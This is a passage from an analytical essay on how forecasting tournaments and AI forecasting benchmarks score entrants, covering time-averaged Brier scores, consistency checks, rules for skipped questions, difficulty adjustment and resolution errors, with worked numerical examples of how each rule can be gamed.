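The 50-day wait reduces noise, but by then only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts on an entrant's dataset questions have come due. The superforecasters' score covers longer horizons. In 2024 it included 422 dataset forecasts over four horizons of up to 180 days, and the one-year forecasts, made in July 2024, came due in July 2025. The difficulty correction can adjust for distant dates being harder for everyone, but it can't show how well a newcomer would have forecast a year ahead.

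Moving the scoring date by a day can reorder a ranking. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared models' estimates of economic statistics with the Bloomberg consensus before each official release, on a scale where zero means as accurate as the consensus. Scoring the models on their forecasts from the day before the release, instead of their last ones, made GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B swap first and second place. That swap means little, because their scores, −0.007 and −0.017, differed by less than the uncertainty. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more serious, since it dropped from −0.029 to −0.132, below a simple statistical baseline.

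### Scoring forecasts that change over time

Many tournaments let forecasters update until a question closes. If only the last forecast counts, whoever answers latest has the most news. The ACE tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran over four years, therefore required a forecast on every question every day. Merkle and Hartman describe how it combined them:

Question score = sum of daily Brier scores ÷ number of days the question was open

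Tournament score = average of the question scores

Each question counts equally, so a day's forecast on a 10-day question carries 30 times the weight of one on a 300-day question. (ACE added up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions. The examples below use the ordinary version.)

Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The evidence supports a 30% chance of yes for the first 90 days, then an announcement raises the chance to 95%, and the question resolves yes.

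| Forecaster | Average over the days forecast | Last forecast only |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from 30% to 95% after the announcement | 0.441 | 0.0025 |
| Says 30% throughout | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Joins after the announcement and says 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Averaging over time reduces the penalty for stale forecasts. The forecaster who ignored a decisive announcement scores only 0.05 worse than the one who acted on it. Averaging also gives a large advantage to forecasters who start late, unless the rules account for the days they missed, as ACE's did by requiring daily forecasts. Volunteers seldom update that often. On PredictionBook, three people made 51% of the 9,230 updates. A program that reruns every morning would beat most volunteers on last-forecast scoring just by updating more often.

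The rules can also set how long an old forecast counts. In an hourly energy-forecasting contest run by the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, a participant who skips a session keeps their latest earlier forecast for that hour or, failing that, one submitted for a longer horizon. If neither exists, the participant gets no score for the day. Skipping a session therefore doesn't remove a difficult hour from the average.

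ACE's formula has a less obvious weakness because a question closes early if the event happens. For example, a question scheduled for 100 days might ask about a vote on day 10 that has a 30% chance of passing. The first ten days make up the whole score if the vote passes, because the question then closes, but only a tenth of it if the vote fails. A forecaster who says 30% for those ten days, and then 0% if the vote fails, has an expected score of 0.153. Saying 81% for the first ten days instead improves the expected score to 0.057.

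The average of the daily Brier scores is not proper, even though each day's score is, because the weight of each day depends on the outcome. Dividing by the scheduled number of days and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero fixes this. Honest forecasts then score 0.021 and exaggerated ones 0.047.

### Checking consistency instead of waiting

Consistency checks produce a score before anything resolves. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked forecasters several logically related questions separately and tested whether the answers fitted together. If a program gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The researchers used the size of that guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. For an event given probability a and its opposite given probability b, it is

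−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The result is zero when a and b add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, and the researchers set that result as the threshold for failing.

More consistent models also tended to forecast better. The correlation between average inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For a second measure of inconsistency, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. But the comparison covered at most 14 forecasters, and general ability explains part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

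The method works at any horizon. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so an evaluator can test long-range forecasts now. They acknowledged that a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass three of their ten types of check. Under the published conditions, however, that forecaster would pass seven, and one who always answers 0% would pass nine.

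| Check | Condition | Always 50% | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal forecasts | Pass | Pass |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | Pass | Pass |
| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | Pass | Pass |
| And | "P and Q" lies within its logical limits | Pass | Pass |
| Or | "P or Q" lies within its logical limits | Pass | Pass |
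| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | Fail | Pass |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | Fail | Pass |
| Chained conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | Fail | Pass |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | Pass | Pass |

Always answering 50% rates as more consistent than OpenAI's o1-mini on the guaranteed-profit measure, where lower scores mean more consistency. It averages 0.04, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini. It scores 0.17, 0.07 and 0.19 on the three checks it fails and zero on the others.

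A forecaster that gives every question the same probability can't pass all ten consistency checks, because the negation check requires that probability to be 50%, and 50% fails at least one other check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues expected that consistency across many checks would be difficult without a coherent model of the world. But a short program could achieve it by giving every simple event a 50% chance and treating events as independent, so that two events have a 25% chance of both happening and a 75% chance of at least one happening. The program would have to identify how the questions are built, but it would need no information about the events.

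When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to agree with one another, the model did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. They warned that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. An evaluator should therefore use the checks to find faults and not to rank entrants, since a failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong but a pass is weak evidence of skill.

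### Forecasting simulated worlds

Simulations can produce long-range outcomes in minutes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on the city-building game Micropolis, the strategy game FreeCiv and the disease simulator Starsim. They ran each world to a chosen point, gave the models a written report on its state and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed the world from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random events.

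The share of replays in which an event happens is an estimate of its true probability, q. For most yes-or-no questions, the researchers could score a forecast f as (f − q)² instead of comparing it with a single outcome. This removes most of the luck from the score, as well as the q(1 − q) term that makes ordinary Brier scores depend on which questions are asked.

In FreeCiv, the models' errors on numeric questions more than doubled when they forecast 150 turns ahead instead of 30. At 150 turns, the actual values exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, compared with no more than 25% for well-calibrated forecasts. The models had underestimated growth, a mistake that would have been mostly undetectable on short-horizon questions. Lee, Merrill and colleagues found the same error in forecasts based on historical US measles data, so it isn't limited to games.

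A simulation can still be gamed. On 750 yes-or-no questions about FreeCiv, the best model had an average error of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for base rates calculated from other FreeCiv games. The models had not seen those games, but FreeCiv is open-source, so a developer could run thousands of games, tabulate how often each kind of event occurs and beat all 24 models with a lookup table. Generating new worlds with the same simulator wouldn't prevent this, because the same base rates would apply. Lee, Merrill and colleagues propose automatically extending the benchmark to new kinds of questions, which would protect it only if developers couldn't practise on them first.

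## Handling questions a forecaster does not answer

Even when the organisers have fixed the questions and the dates, entrants can change which questions count towards their score by leaving some blank. Suppose half the questions in a test have a true chance of 95% and the other half have a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who knows these odds and answers every question has an expected Brier score of 0.149. Answering only the 95% questions lowers that to 0.0475, which looks about three times as good.

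Forecasters leave many questions unanswered without trying to game the evaluation. A program may crash while a question is open, and volunteers tend to forecast whatever interests them. The evaluator still needs a rule for handling missing forecasts, and each rule rewards different behavior.

### What each rule rewards

The table below applies five rules to the same example, assuming that the market price equals the true chance and that the other forecasters are less accurate. The others all say 80% on the near-certainties, and on each coin toss half say 30% and half say 70%. A forecaster's lead is the others' average Brier score minus the forecaster's own.

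| Rule | Answers everything | Only near-certainties | Only coin tosses | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore blanks (lower is better) | 0.149 | 0.0475 | 0.25 | No score |
| Fill blanks with 50% (lower is better) | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fill blanks with the market price (lower is better) | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Average lead per question answered (higher is better) | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.040 | No score |
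| Total lead over 100 questions, zero for blanks (higher is better) | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

Filling a blank with 50% scores it as if the entrant had answered 50%. Skipping a coin toss then neither helps nor hurts the entrant, while skipping a near-certainty worsens the expected Brier score on that question from 0.0475 to 0.25. The rule also penalizes entrants who leave blanks by accident. Where 30% of questions resolve yes, as on Metaculus, answering 30% to everything has an expected score of 0.21, so a blank scores worse than a guess that takes no research.

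If the evaluator fills blanks with the market price, skipping a question copies the market's forecast, and an entrant who answers nothing ties with one who knows the true odds of every event.

Ranking forecasters by their average lead over the others reverses the incentive to skip hard questions. A forecaster who knows the odds does best by skipping near-certain questions, because the others make bigger mistakes on questions with odds near 50%. Average lead therefore rewards finding questions that others get badly wrong. Ranking by total lead gives a good forecaster a reason to answer every question. But a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others on some topic still gains by skipping it, because a skipped question scores zero and a worse forecast than the others' scores below zero.

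Total scores also reward answering more questions if points are easy to earn. Metaculus's Baseline score, for instance, gives 0 for answering 50% and 100 for a perfect answer to a yes-or-no question. On questions with a 95% chance of resolving yes, a forecaster who says 95% earns about 71 points per question on average, and one who says 80% earns about 58. The less accurate forecaster therefore has a higher expected total from answering 100 such questions (5,781 points) than the more accurate one has from answering 80 (5,709).

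### What Metaculus tried

Until late 2023, Metaculus's main ranking used total Metaculus points, which compared each forecaster with both chance and other forecasters. The scoring rule was proper, but many questions gave points even to someone who was as wrong as possible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a 2021 column on prediction markets. Someone who spent a second each entering random numbers on a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour researching one.

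A proper scoring rule can still reward people just for answering. Adding 20 points to every possible result doesn't change which probability is best to state, but it gives everyone who answers 20 extra points. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that the points gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast a question and how much effort to put in.

Anthony Aguirre, who founded Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so a small reward for taking part is worthwhile. He also argued that people farming points would do little harm, because their best strategy was to repeat the crowd forecast, which leaves it unchanged. That is a reasonable defence of the crowd forecast but not of the ranking, which people could climb by copying the crowd.

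When Metaculus replaced its points system, it wanted one of the new rankings to recognise people who forecast a few questions carefully. It first ranked everyone by average Peer score, but the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the leaders were people who had answered between 30 and 40. Raising or lowering the minimum still put people who had answered close to the minimum at the top.

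Among many forecasters of similar ability, those who answer the fewest questions will have both the highest and the lowest average scores, because averages over fewer questions vary more. The size of this effect can be estimated from the results of GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament with an average Peer score of 18.9 over 288 questions. Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 22.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. For a forecaster with the same spread, the standard error of the average is 16 points after four questions, 5.8 after 30 and 1.9 after 288.

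Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40:

Peer Accuracy = sum of Peer scores ÷ the larger of 40 and the number of questions answered

A forecaster who averages +32 on four questions now gets 3.2, well below one who averages +15 on 40 questions. A forecaster who falls one question short still appears in the ranking.

This rule still gives good forecasters a reason to skip questions. Suppose someone with an average of +20 over 40 questions expects +10 on the next one. Answering it would probably improve the crowd forecast, but it would lower the person's average. Metaculus acknowledged the problem and suggested letting users choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question counts towards their average. That would remove the reason to skip, but it would also let people choose which questions they are judged on.

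The same problem arises when a forecaster joins a question late. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines coverage as the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active prediction, and the time before the first prediction scores zero. If the forecaster with an average of +20 joins a question halfway through and earns +20 from then on, the question counts as +10 and the average drops to 19.8. Metaculus also suggested weighting each question by coverage, which would keep the average at 20.

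A zero is also harder to earn on the Peer score than on the Baseline score, because matching the average forecaster is much harder than answering 50%.

For tournaments, Metaculus originally used a formula that multiplied by coverage:

Take = e^(score) × coverage

Under the earlier rules, the score compared a forecaster's total with the median of the other forecasts, and prizes were proportional to the "take", which depended on both the score and the share of questions forecast. At the same score, forecasting only half the questions halved the take, so skipping the rest increased the take only if it raised the score by more than 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Since March 2024, a forecaster's rank has depended on the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for unanswered questions, and prizes have been proportional to the square of that sum. A forecaster who answers half the questions now gets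 about a quarter of the prize they would get for answering all of them equally well.

### The Good Judgment approach

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme, picked the first superforecasters by their rank at the end of each season. Seasons lasted about nine months and usually included over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Ranks based on that many questions depend much less on luck than an average score over five questions does.

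The questions a forecaster chooses to answer might also indicate their ability. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) investigated whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently, and whether an evaluator could use those choices to estimate ability. If they do choose differently, a rule that gives every unanswered question the same value discards some of that evidence.

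Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has ranked people in its challenges by an Accuracy Score, which measures how far their Brier scores differ from the crowd's. The site compares the scores every day and carries an old forecast forward until its author updates it. A person who beats the crowd by 0.05 on all 100 days of a question therefore gets more credit than one who beats it by 0.10 on only the last 20 days, so the ranking partly measures diligence. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, a paper from the University of St. Gallen, criticizes the Accuracy Score for a different reason, that it doesn't properly account for when people made their bad forecasts.

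### Missed questions in AI tournaments

According to Dominus, a model must answer at least 95% of ForecastBench's questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters a forecast of 50% for each question the model leaves unanswered.

Each half of that rule addresses a problem that the other does not. If ForecastBench ignored the gaps, an entrant in the example above could skip 5% of the questions, all of them coin tosses, and improve its score from 0.149 to 0.143. That gain is small but enough to matter between close competitors, and filling the gaps with 50% removes it. The coverage requirement keeps out entrants whose scores would be based largely on filled-in answers.

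Missing questions by accident can hurt an entrant's score under this rule. If an entrant misses 5% of the questions, all about events with a 2% chance of happening, its average Brier score gets about 0.012 worse. A developer can avoid this by having the program submit a sensible default, such as the shown price, whenever the main system fails. Some of the entry's answers are then copied, which is another reason to publish how many came from the default.

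FutureEval's bot tournament ranks entrants by total Peer score. In spring 2026, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but answered too few of the 297 questions to place there. winstonBot answered 137 and came 21st, and futuresearch answered 51 and came 41st. Metaculus pointed out that both may have been lucky, and said it uses totals because they encourage bots to answer more questions, which makes the averages more precise.

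But totals also penalise good forecasters for missing questions. Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut had almost identical averages, 18.25 and 18.26, but Atlas came second with 290 questions answered and Chestnut came fifth with 228. Chestnut's average is less certain, but these figures are no evidence that it forecast worse.

Missed questions alone can decide a bot's rank. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot that spring, has estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. The gap between first and second place in the spring tournament was 149 points. Missed questions matter to someone who wants to run a bot unattended, but someone studying how well language models forecast should also look at the average scores, their confidence intervals, and the number of questions behind each.

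### When abstaining is a skill

Leaving a question blank is sometimes right. An adviser who admits to knowing nothing about a topic is more useful than one who bluffs, provided the client can ask somebody else. Researchers who study factual questions can measure the ability to recognize when not to answer, which they call selective answering or abstention.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models, one that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

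| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 5% | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| Answers 80% | 8% | 72% |

Suppose one model answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% with lower accuracy. The cautious model gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Neither count shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions that a model gets wrong.

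Zhang and colleagues compare models' error rates at matched coverage, meaning on the same number of answers. They take the model that answered more questions, rank its answers by confidence, and keep only the most confident ones, as many as the other model gave. Doing this at every level of coverage produces a curve for each model, and a lower curve is better.

In the coin-toss example, matched coverage removes the skipper's advantage. The forecaster who answered everything would also score 0.0475 on the half of the questions where its forecasts were most extreme, so the two tie.

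When two models answer the same share of questions, one can have a lower error rate because its answers are better, even if it is no better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by checking what share of the withheld answers would have been wrong. It was 84.3% for models trained to abstain using a method called TruthRL, and 84.6% for the original models with a separate program estimating confidence. Since these shares were nearly equal, the trained models' lower error rates came from better answers.

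An evaluator can require entrants to answer every question and, before any question resolves, to rank their answers by how willing they would be to withdraw them. Entrants then can't gain by leaving questions blank, and the evaluator can calculate a score at any coverage (the share of questions counted) by dropping the answers each entrant was most willing to withdraw.

Abstaining matters less for probability forecasts than for factual answers, because a forecaster can already express doubt by answering 50% or giving the base rate. Abstaining is most useful when a better fallback is available, such as a crowd forecast. The forecaster then needs to know when it can improve on that fallback, as traders do when they choose their bets.

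*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024), one of the first serious attempts to match human crowds with a language model, tested how well a system could choose when to forecast. The system searched for news and combined six forecasts from versions of GPT-4. On an initial set of resolved questions, it did best against the crowd when the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, when the question had opened recently, and when the search had found enough relevant articles. Halawi and colleagues then used those conditions to decide when the system should forecast on later questions.

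| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

Halawi and colleagues reported that the system was clearly worse than the crowd across all the questions but slightly better on the selected 22%. The selection was fair in the sense that anyone could have applied the conditions before knowing the outcomes. It favored questions on which the crowd was weak rather than easy questions, since the system's own Brier score was much worse on them.

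The evidence for a real advantage is thin, though. The lead of 0.007 is not much larger than the standard errors of the two scores (0.005 and 0.004), which Halawi and colleagues say are probably too small. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on these questions, not much worse than the system or the crowd. On uncertain questions, the system's lead fell from 0.047 in the initial set, where the researchers discovered the pattern, to 0.002 in the later one. When someone picks the conditions under which a forecaster looks best, some of the advantage will probably disappear on new questions.

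The selected forecasts would also have helped little in practice. Using the system on its chosen 22% and the crowd on the rest would have improved the crowd's overall score by roughly 0.0015, while averaging the two forecasts on every question improved it by 0.003.

Filling blanks with the crowd forecast makes sense when the evaluator wants to know how much a system improves on the crowd, because a system that skips every question then gets an improvement of zero. The same rule fails on an ordinary leaderboard because entrants get full credit for the accuracy of the crowd forecasts filled in for them.

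### Adjusting for difficulty

Filling gaps works only when there are few of them. It can't help ForecastBench compare a model released in 2026 with one that stopped taking part in 2024, because almost every question would be blank for one or the other. Bastani and colleagues handle this by estimating how hard each question was and correcting the scores. For dataset questions they use a two-way fixed effects model, which splits each score into two parts and an error:

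score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

A question effect is high if everyone who answered the question scored badly. A forecaster effect is low (good) if the forecaster did better than others on the same questions. The invented example below has no errors, its scores are Brier scores, and a dash means no answer.

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Plain average | Adjusted score |
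|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 | **0.13** |
| B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.09 | – | – | **0.08** | 0.19 |

By plain average, C is far ahead and A comes last. But A beat B by 0.03 on every question they both answered, and C lost to B by 0.03 on both questions they shared. Only differences between forecasters matter, so B's effect can be set to zero, which makes A's −0.03 and C's +0.03. Subtracting these effects from the scores gives question effects of 0.04, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.30, which average 0.16. Adding each forecaster's effect to that average gives adjusted scores of 0.13 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.19 for C, which reverses the original ranking. With real scores, the gap between two forecasters varies from question to question, so a computer finds the effects that leave the smallest total squared error.

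The adjustment can change ranks only when forecasters have answered different questions. If everyone answers the same questions, it subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's average, so the ranks stay the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves the equivalent result for subtracting the market's score and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data.

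Comparing forecasters directly requires questions in common. GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare the two only through other models whose questions overlapped with both. Good Judgment called the method "a serious attempt" but objected that the comparison was extrapolated rather than head-to-head. A chain of comparisons is less certain than a direct one. If each of three links has an independent standard error of 0.005, the chain's standard error is about 0.009, almost half the 0.02 gap that Bastani and colleagues reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

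A chain can also drift if the linking models' forecasting ability changes. The formula assumes that this ability is constant, but an old model's training data becomes more outdated over time. If its scores get worse for that reason, the calculation will overestimate the questions' difficulty and give newer models too much credit for answering them. Dominus reports that ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, which should limit this effect.

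For market questions on the main leaderboard, where the difficulty is the market's own Brier score, the correction is a simple subtraction:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Suppose the market price is 90% and a forecaster says 80%. If the answer is yes, the forecaster scores 0.04 and the market 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03. If the answer is no, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the market 0.81, so the adjusted score is −0.17. A lower adjusted score is still better. The benchmark uses the price from the day forecasts are due, which is more recent than the price shown.

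Because every market question has a price, this method doesn't need a chain of models. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Comparing that with a 2026 model's adjusted score requires no shared questions, but it assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the adjustment favours the superforecasters.

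### Where the adjustment fails

Both versions of the adjustment assume that a forecaster's lead or deficit is about the same on easy and hard questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything violates this assumption. That forecaster scores 0.25 on every question, while the market in the opening example scores 0.0475 on near-certainties and 0.25 on coin tosses. The forecaster therefore trails the market by 0.2025 on near-certainties and ties it on coin tosses.

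| Questions answered | Brier score of always answering 50% | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.149 | +0.101 |
| Only near-certainties | 0.25 | 0.0475 | +0.2025 |
| Only coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecaster with no information can tie with a perfect market by answering only the questions that are effectively coin tosses and giving each a probability of 50%. An evaluator who adjusts scores for question difficulty still needs a coverage requirement, because otherwise entrants can skip the questions on which they would lose to the market.

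Dominus measured how far real forecasters depart from the assumption. Across ForecastBench's market questions, when the market's Brier score was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.674 higher. The adjustment works as intended if this figure, called the pass-through, is 1. At 0.674, subtracting the market's full score overcorrects on hard questions. If two equally good forecasters answer different sets, and the market scores 0.05 on one set and 0.15 on the other, the forecaster with the harder set will look better by (1 − 0.674) × 0.10, or about 0.033, which is nearly twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

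The pass-through probably exaggerates how much an entrant could gain by choosing questions, because the market's Brier score depends on the outcome, which nobody knows in advance. A forecaster who gives 80% when the market is at 90% scores 0.01 worse on average if the market's probability is correct. But the forecaster's score differs by 0.60 between the two outcomes while the market's differs by 0.80, so the pass-through is 0.75. Timid forecasts can therefore bring the pass-through well below 1 without any skill on hard questions.

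Entrants can see beforehand how close the price is to 50%. Dominus's comparison by price showed that this also matters, though much less for the strongest entrants than for the average one. Requiring entrants to answer at least 95% of questions leaves them little room to exploit this within a round. Across rounds, the mix of questions can still favour one entrant over another by accident.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters, but an evaluator should also test it on the real entrants, for example by calculating adjusted scores separately for questions with prices near 50% and questions with prices near 0 or 100%. If two entrants change places between the groups, their overall order depends on the mix of questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, is a more flexible model in which some questions separate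 strong and weak forecasters better than others. Prophet Arena uses it to give less weight to questions that separate them poorly.

Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered avoids the assumption, but it shrinks the sample. In the table of three forecasters, A and C have just one question in common.

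## Choosing the scoring rule

The evaluator has to reduce the forecasts and outcomes to a number. Paleka and colleagues list four measures that evaluations of AI forecasters usually report: accuracy, calibration, the Brier score and the log score. ForecastBench has added its own scale, the Brier Index, and Metaculus has added the Peer score. Relying on any one of these six measures alone can be misleading.

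### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 100%. Both are right 60% of the time, so their expected accuracy is the same, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. Yang and colleagues use these two values to illustrate how the Brier score can be used to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

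High accuracy is also easy to achieve when one answer is much more common than the other. On the questions Bosse and colleagues generated automatically, always answering no would have been right 70.6% of the time. If every event in a set has a 5% chance, always answering no is right 95% of the time, and a forecaster who knows the odds can do no better. Someone who gives a bank failure a 30% chance when everyone else gives it 2% has given a useful warning, but gets no credit for it even if the bank fails, because accuracy counts both forecasts as a no.

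Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but not as the main measure for yes-or-no questions. Newer benchmarks still report it, including *WorldReasoner* (2026), which tests language-model agents and also reports Brier and log scores. *WorldReasoner*'s Brier score for multiple-choice questions has a different flaw, which is that it uses only the forecaster's confidence c in the option it selected. The score is (1 − c)² if that option is right and c² if it is wrong.

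Suppose an evaluation scores only the squared error on a forecaster's top pick, with lower scores being better. In an election where two candidates have a 49% chance each and two have 1% each, a forecaster who honestly gives a front-runner 49% has an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives one of the 1% candidates just over 25%, and the other three candidates just under 25% each, does better, with an expected score of about 0.07. Measuring accuracy would expose this trick, because that top pick wins only 1% of the time. Adding up the squared errors for all four candidates removes the advantage, because the honest forecaster then has an expected score of 0.52 and the other 0.75.

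### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Evaluators usually check this by grouping forecasts of similar probability into bins. Someone who only knows the base rate can do very well on this check. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question for each on whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

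| | 1% for everyone | Front-runners named |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and actual frequency | 1% forecast, 1% happened | 10% forecast, 20% happened; 0.5% forecast, 0% happened |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Refinement | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will be pope. The second is more useful, and both the Brier score and the log score rank it higher. In the decomposition of the Brier score, the second forecaster loses 0.0005 on calibration but gains 0.0019 on refinement, which measures how well a forecaster tells events apart.

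The second forecaster's calibration error may be due to chance. The observed frequency across five questions can be 0% or 20%, but not 10%. If five independent events each had exactly a 10% chance, the observed frequency would typically differ from 10% by about 13 percentage points. Forecasters who use many different probabilities have fewer questions in each group, so chance makes them look worse calibrated. A developer can therefore improve a program's measured calibration by moving its forecasts towards the base rate, but this makes them less informative.

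Calibration is still worth publishing, because readers need to know whether to trust a program's forecast of 90%. Evaluators should report refinement alongside it and rank entrants by a score that includes both.

### Rare events and coin tosses

The Brier score includes both, but its average over a mix of questions depends mostly on the uncertain ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The last column gives the log scores, assuming that this improvement comes from calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%.

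| Forecaster | Brier score, coin tosses | Brier score, rare events | Overall Brier score | Overall log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | −0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.347 |
| Better on coin tosses | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | −0.338 |

To achieve the gain on coin-toss questions, a forecaster must pick the right side 82% of the time. But calibrated forecasts that pick the right side 72% of the time would improve the score as much as perfect foresight about rare events. A benchmark that ranks by average Brier score will therefore favour developers who work on the uncertain questions, even if its users care most about wars and bank failures.

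The two specialists nearly tie under the log score because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. That error worsens the expected Brier score as much as saying 50.9% for a fair coin would, and the expected log score as much as saying about 56%.

Neither weighting suits every purpose. An evaluator can publish separate averages for questions with low, medium and high base rates, so readers can see which questions account for a forecaster's lead. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, log score and calibration.

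The choice between proper rules also matters when developers train their models on one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper rules as training objectives for yes-or-no forecasts. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was also best at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. The differences in overall accuracy were fairly small, but small differences can decide the order of a close leaderboard. If an evaluator announces the ranking rule in advance, a developer can train on it and score slightly better than an equally good rival who trained on another rule. If the evaluator also publishes a second proper score, readers can see when a lead appears on only one of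 them and treat it with suspicion.

### When questions resolve wrongly

All these scores assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Paleka and colleagues point to repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, and to error rates of 1–5% when a program resolved questions using the AI search engine Perplexity. When such errors occur, the log score penalizes forecasters who were confident and right most heavily.

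Paleka and colleagues work out how much caution this rewards in a simple model. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator records the wrong answer to a share η of questions, chosen at random. A forecaster who states the true probability every time has an expected penalty (the log score with its sign reversed) of

½ + η

A second forecaster also knows the true probabilities but clamps them, raising any forecast below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. That changes the expected penalty to

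½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

The penalty is lowest where 1/(1 − t) = 1 + 2η, which gives

t = 2η ÷ (1 + 2η)

| Share of wrong resolutions | Best clamp | Improvement in average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 5.7% | 0.0017 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 0.0047 |

If the evaluator records 3% of answers wrongly, the forecaster does best by keeping every forecast between 5.7% and 94.3%. The average gain is small because only about 11% of the questions in this model fall outside that range, but the gain on a near-certain question is much larger. For example, if an event has a 0.1% chance, the evaluator will record a yes about 3.1% of the time. A forecast of 0.1% then has an expected log score of −0.215, compared with −0.138 for a forecast of 3.1%.

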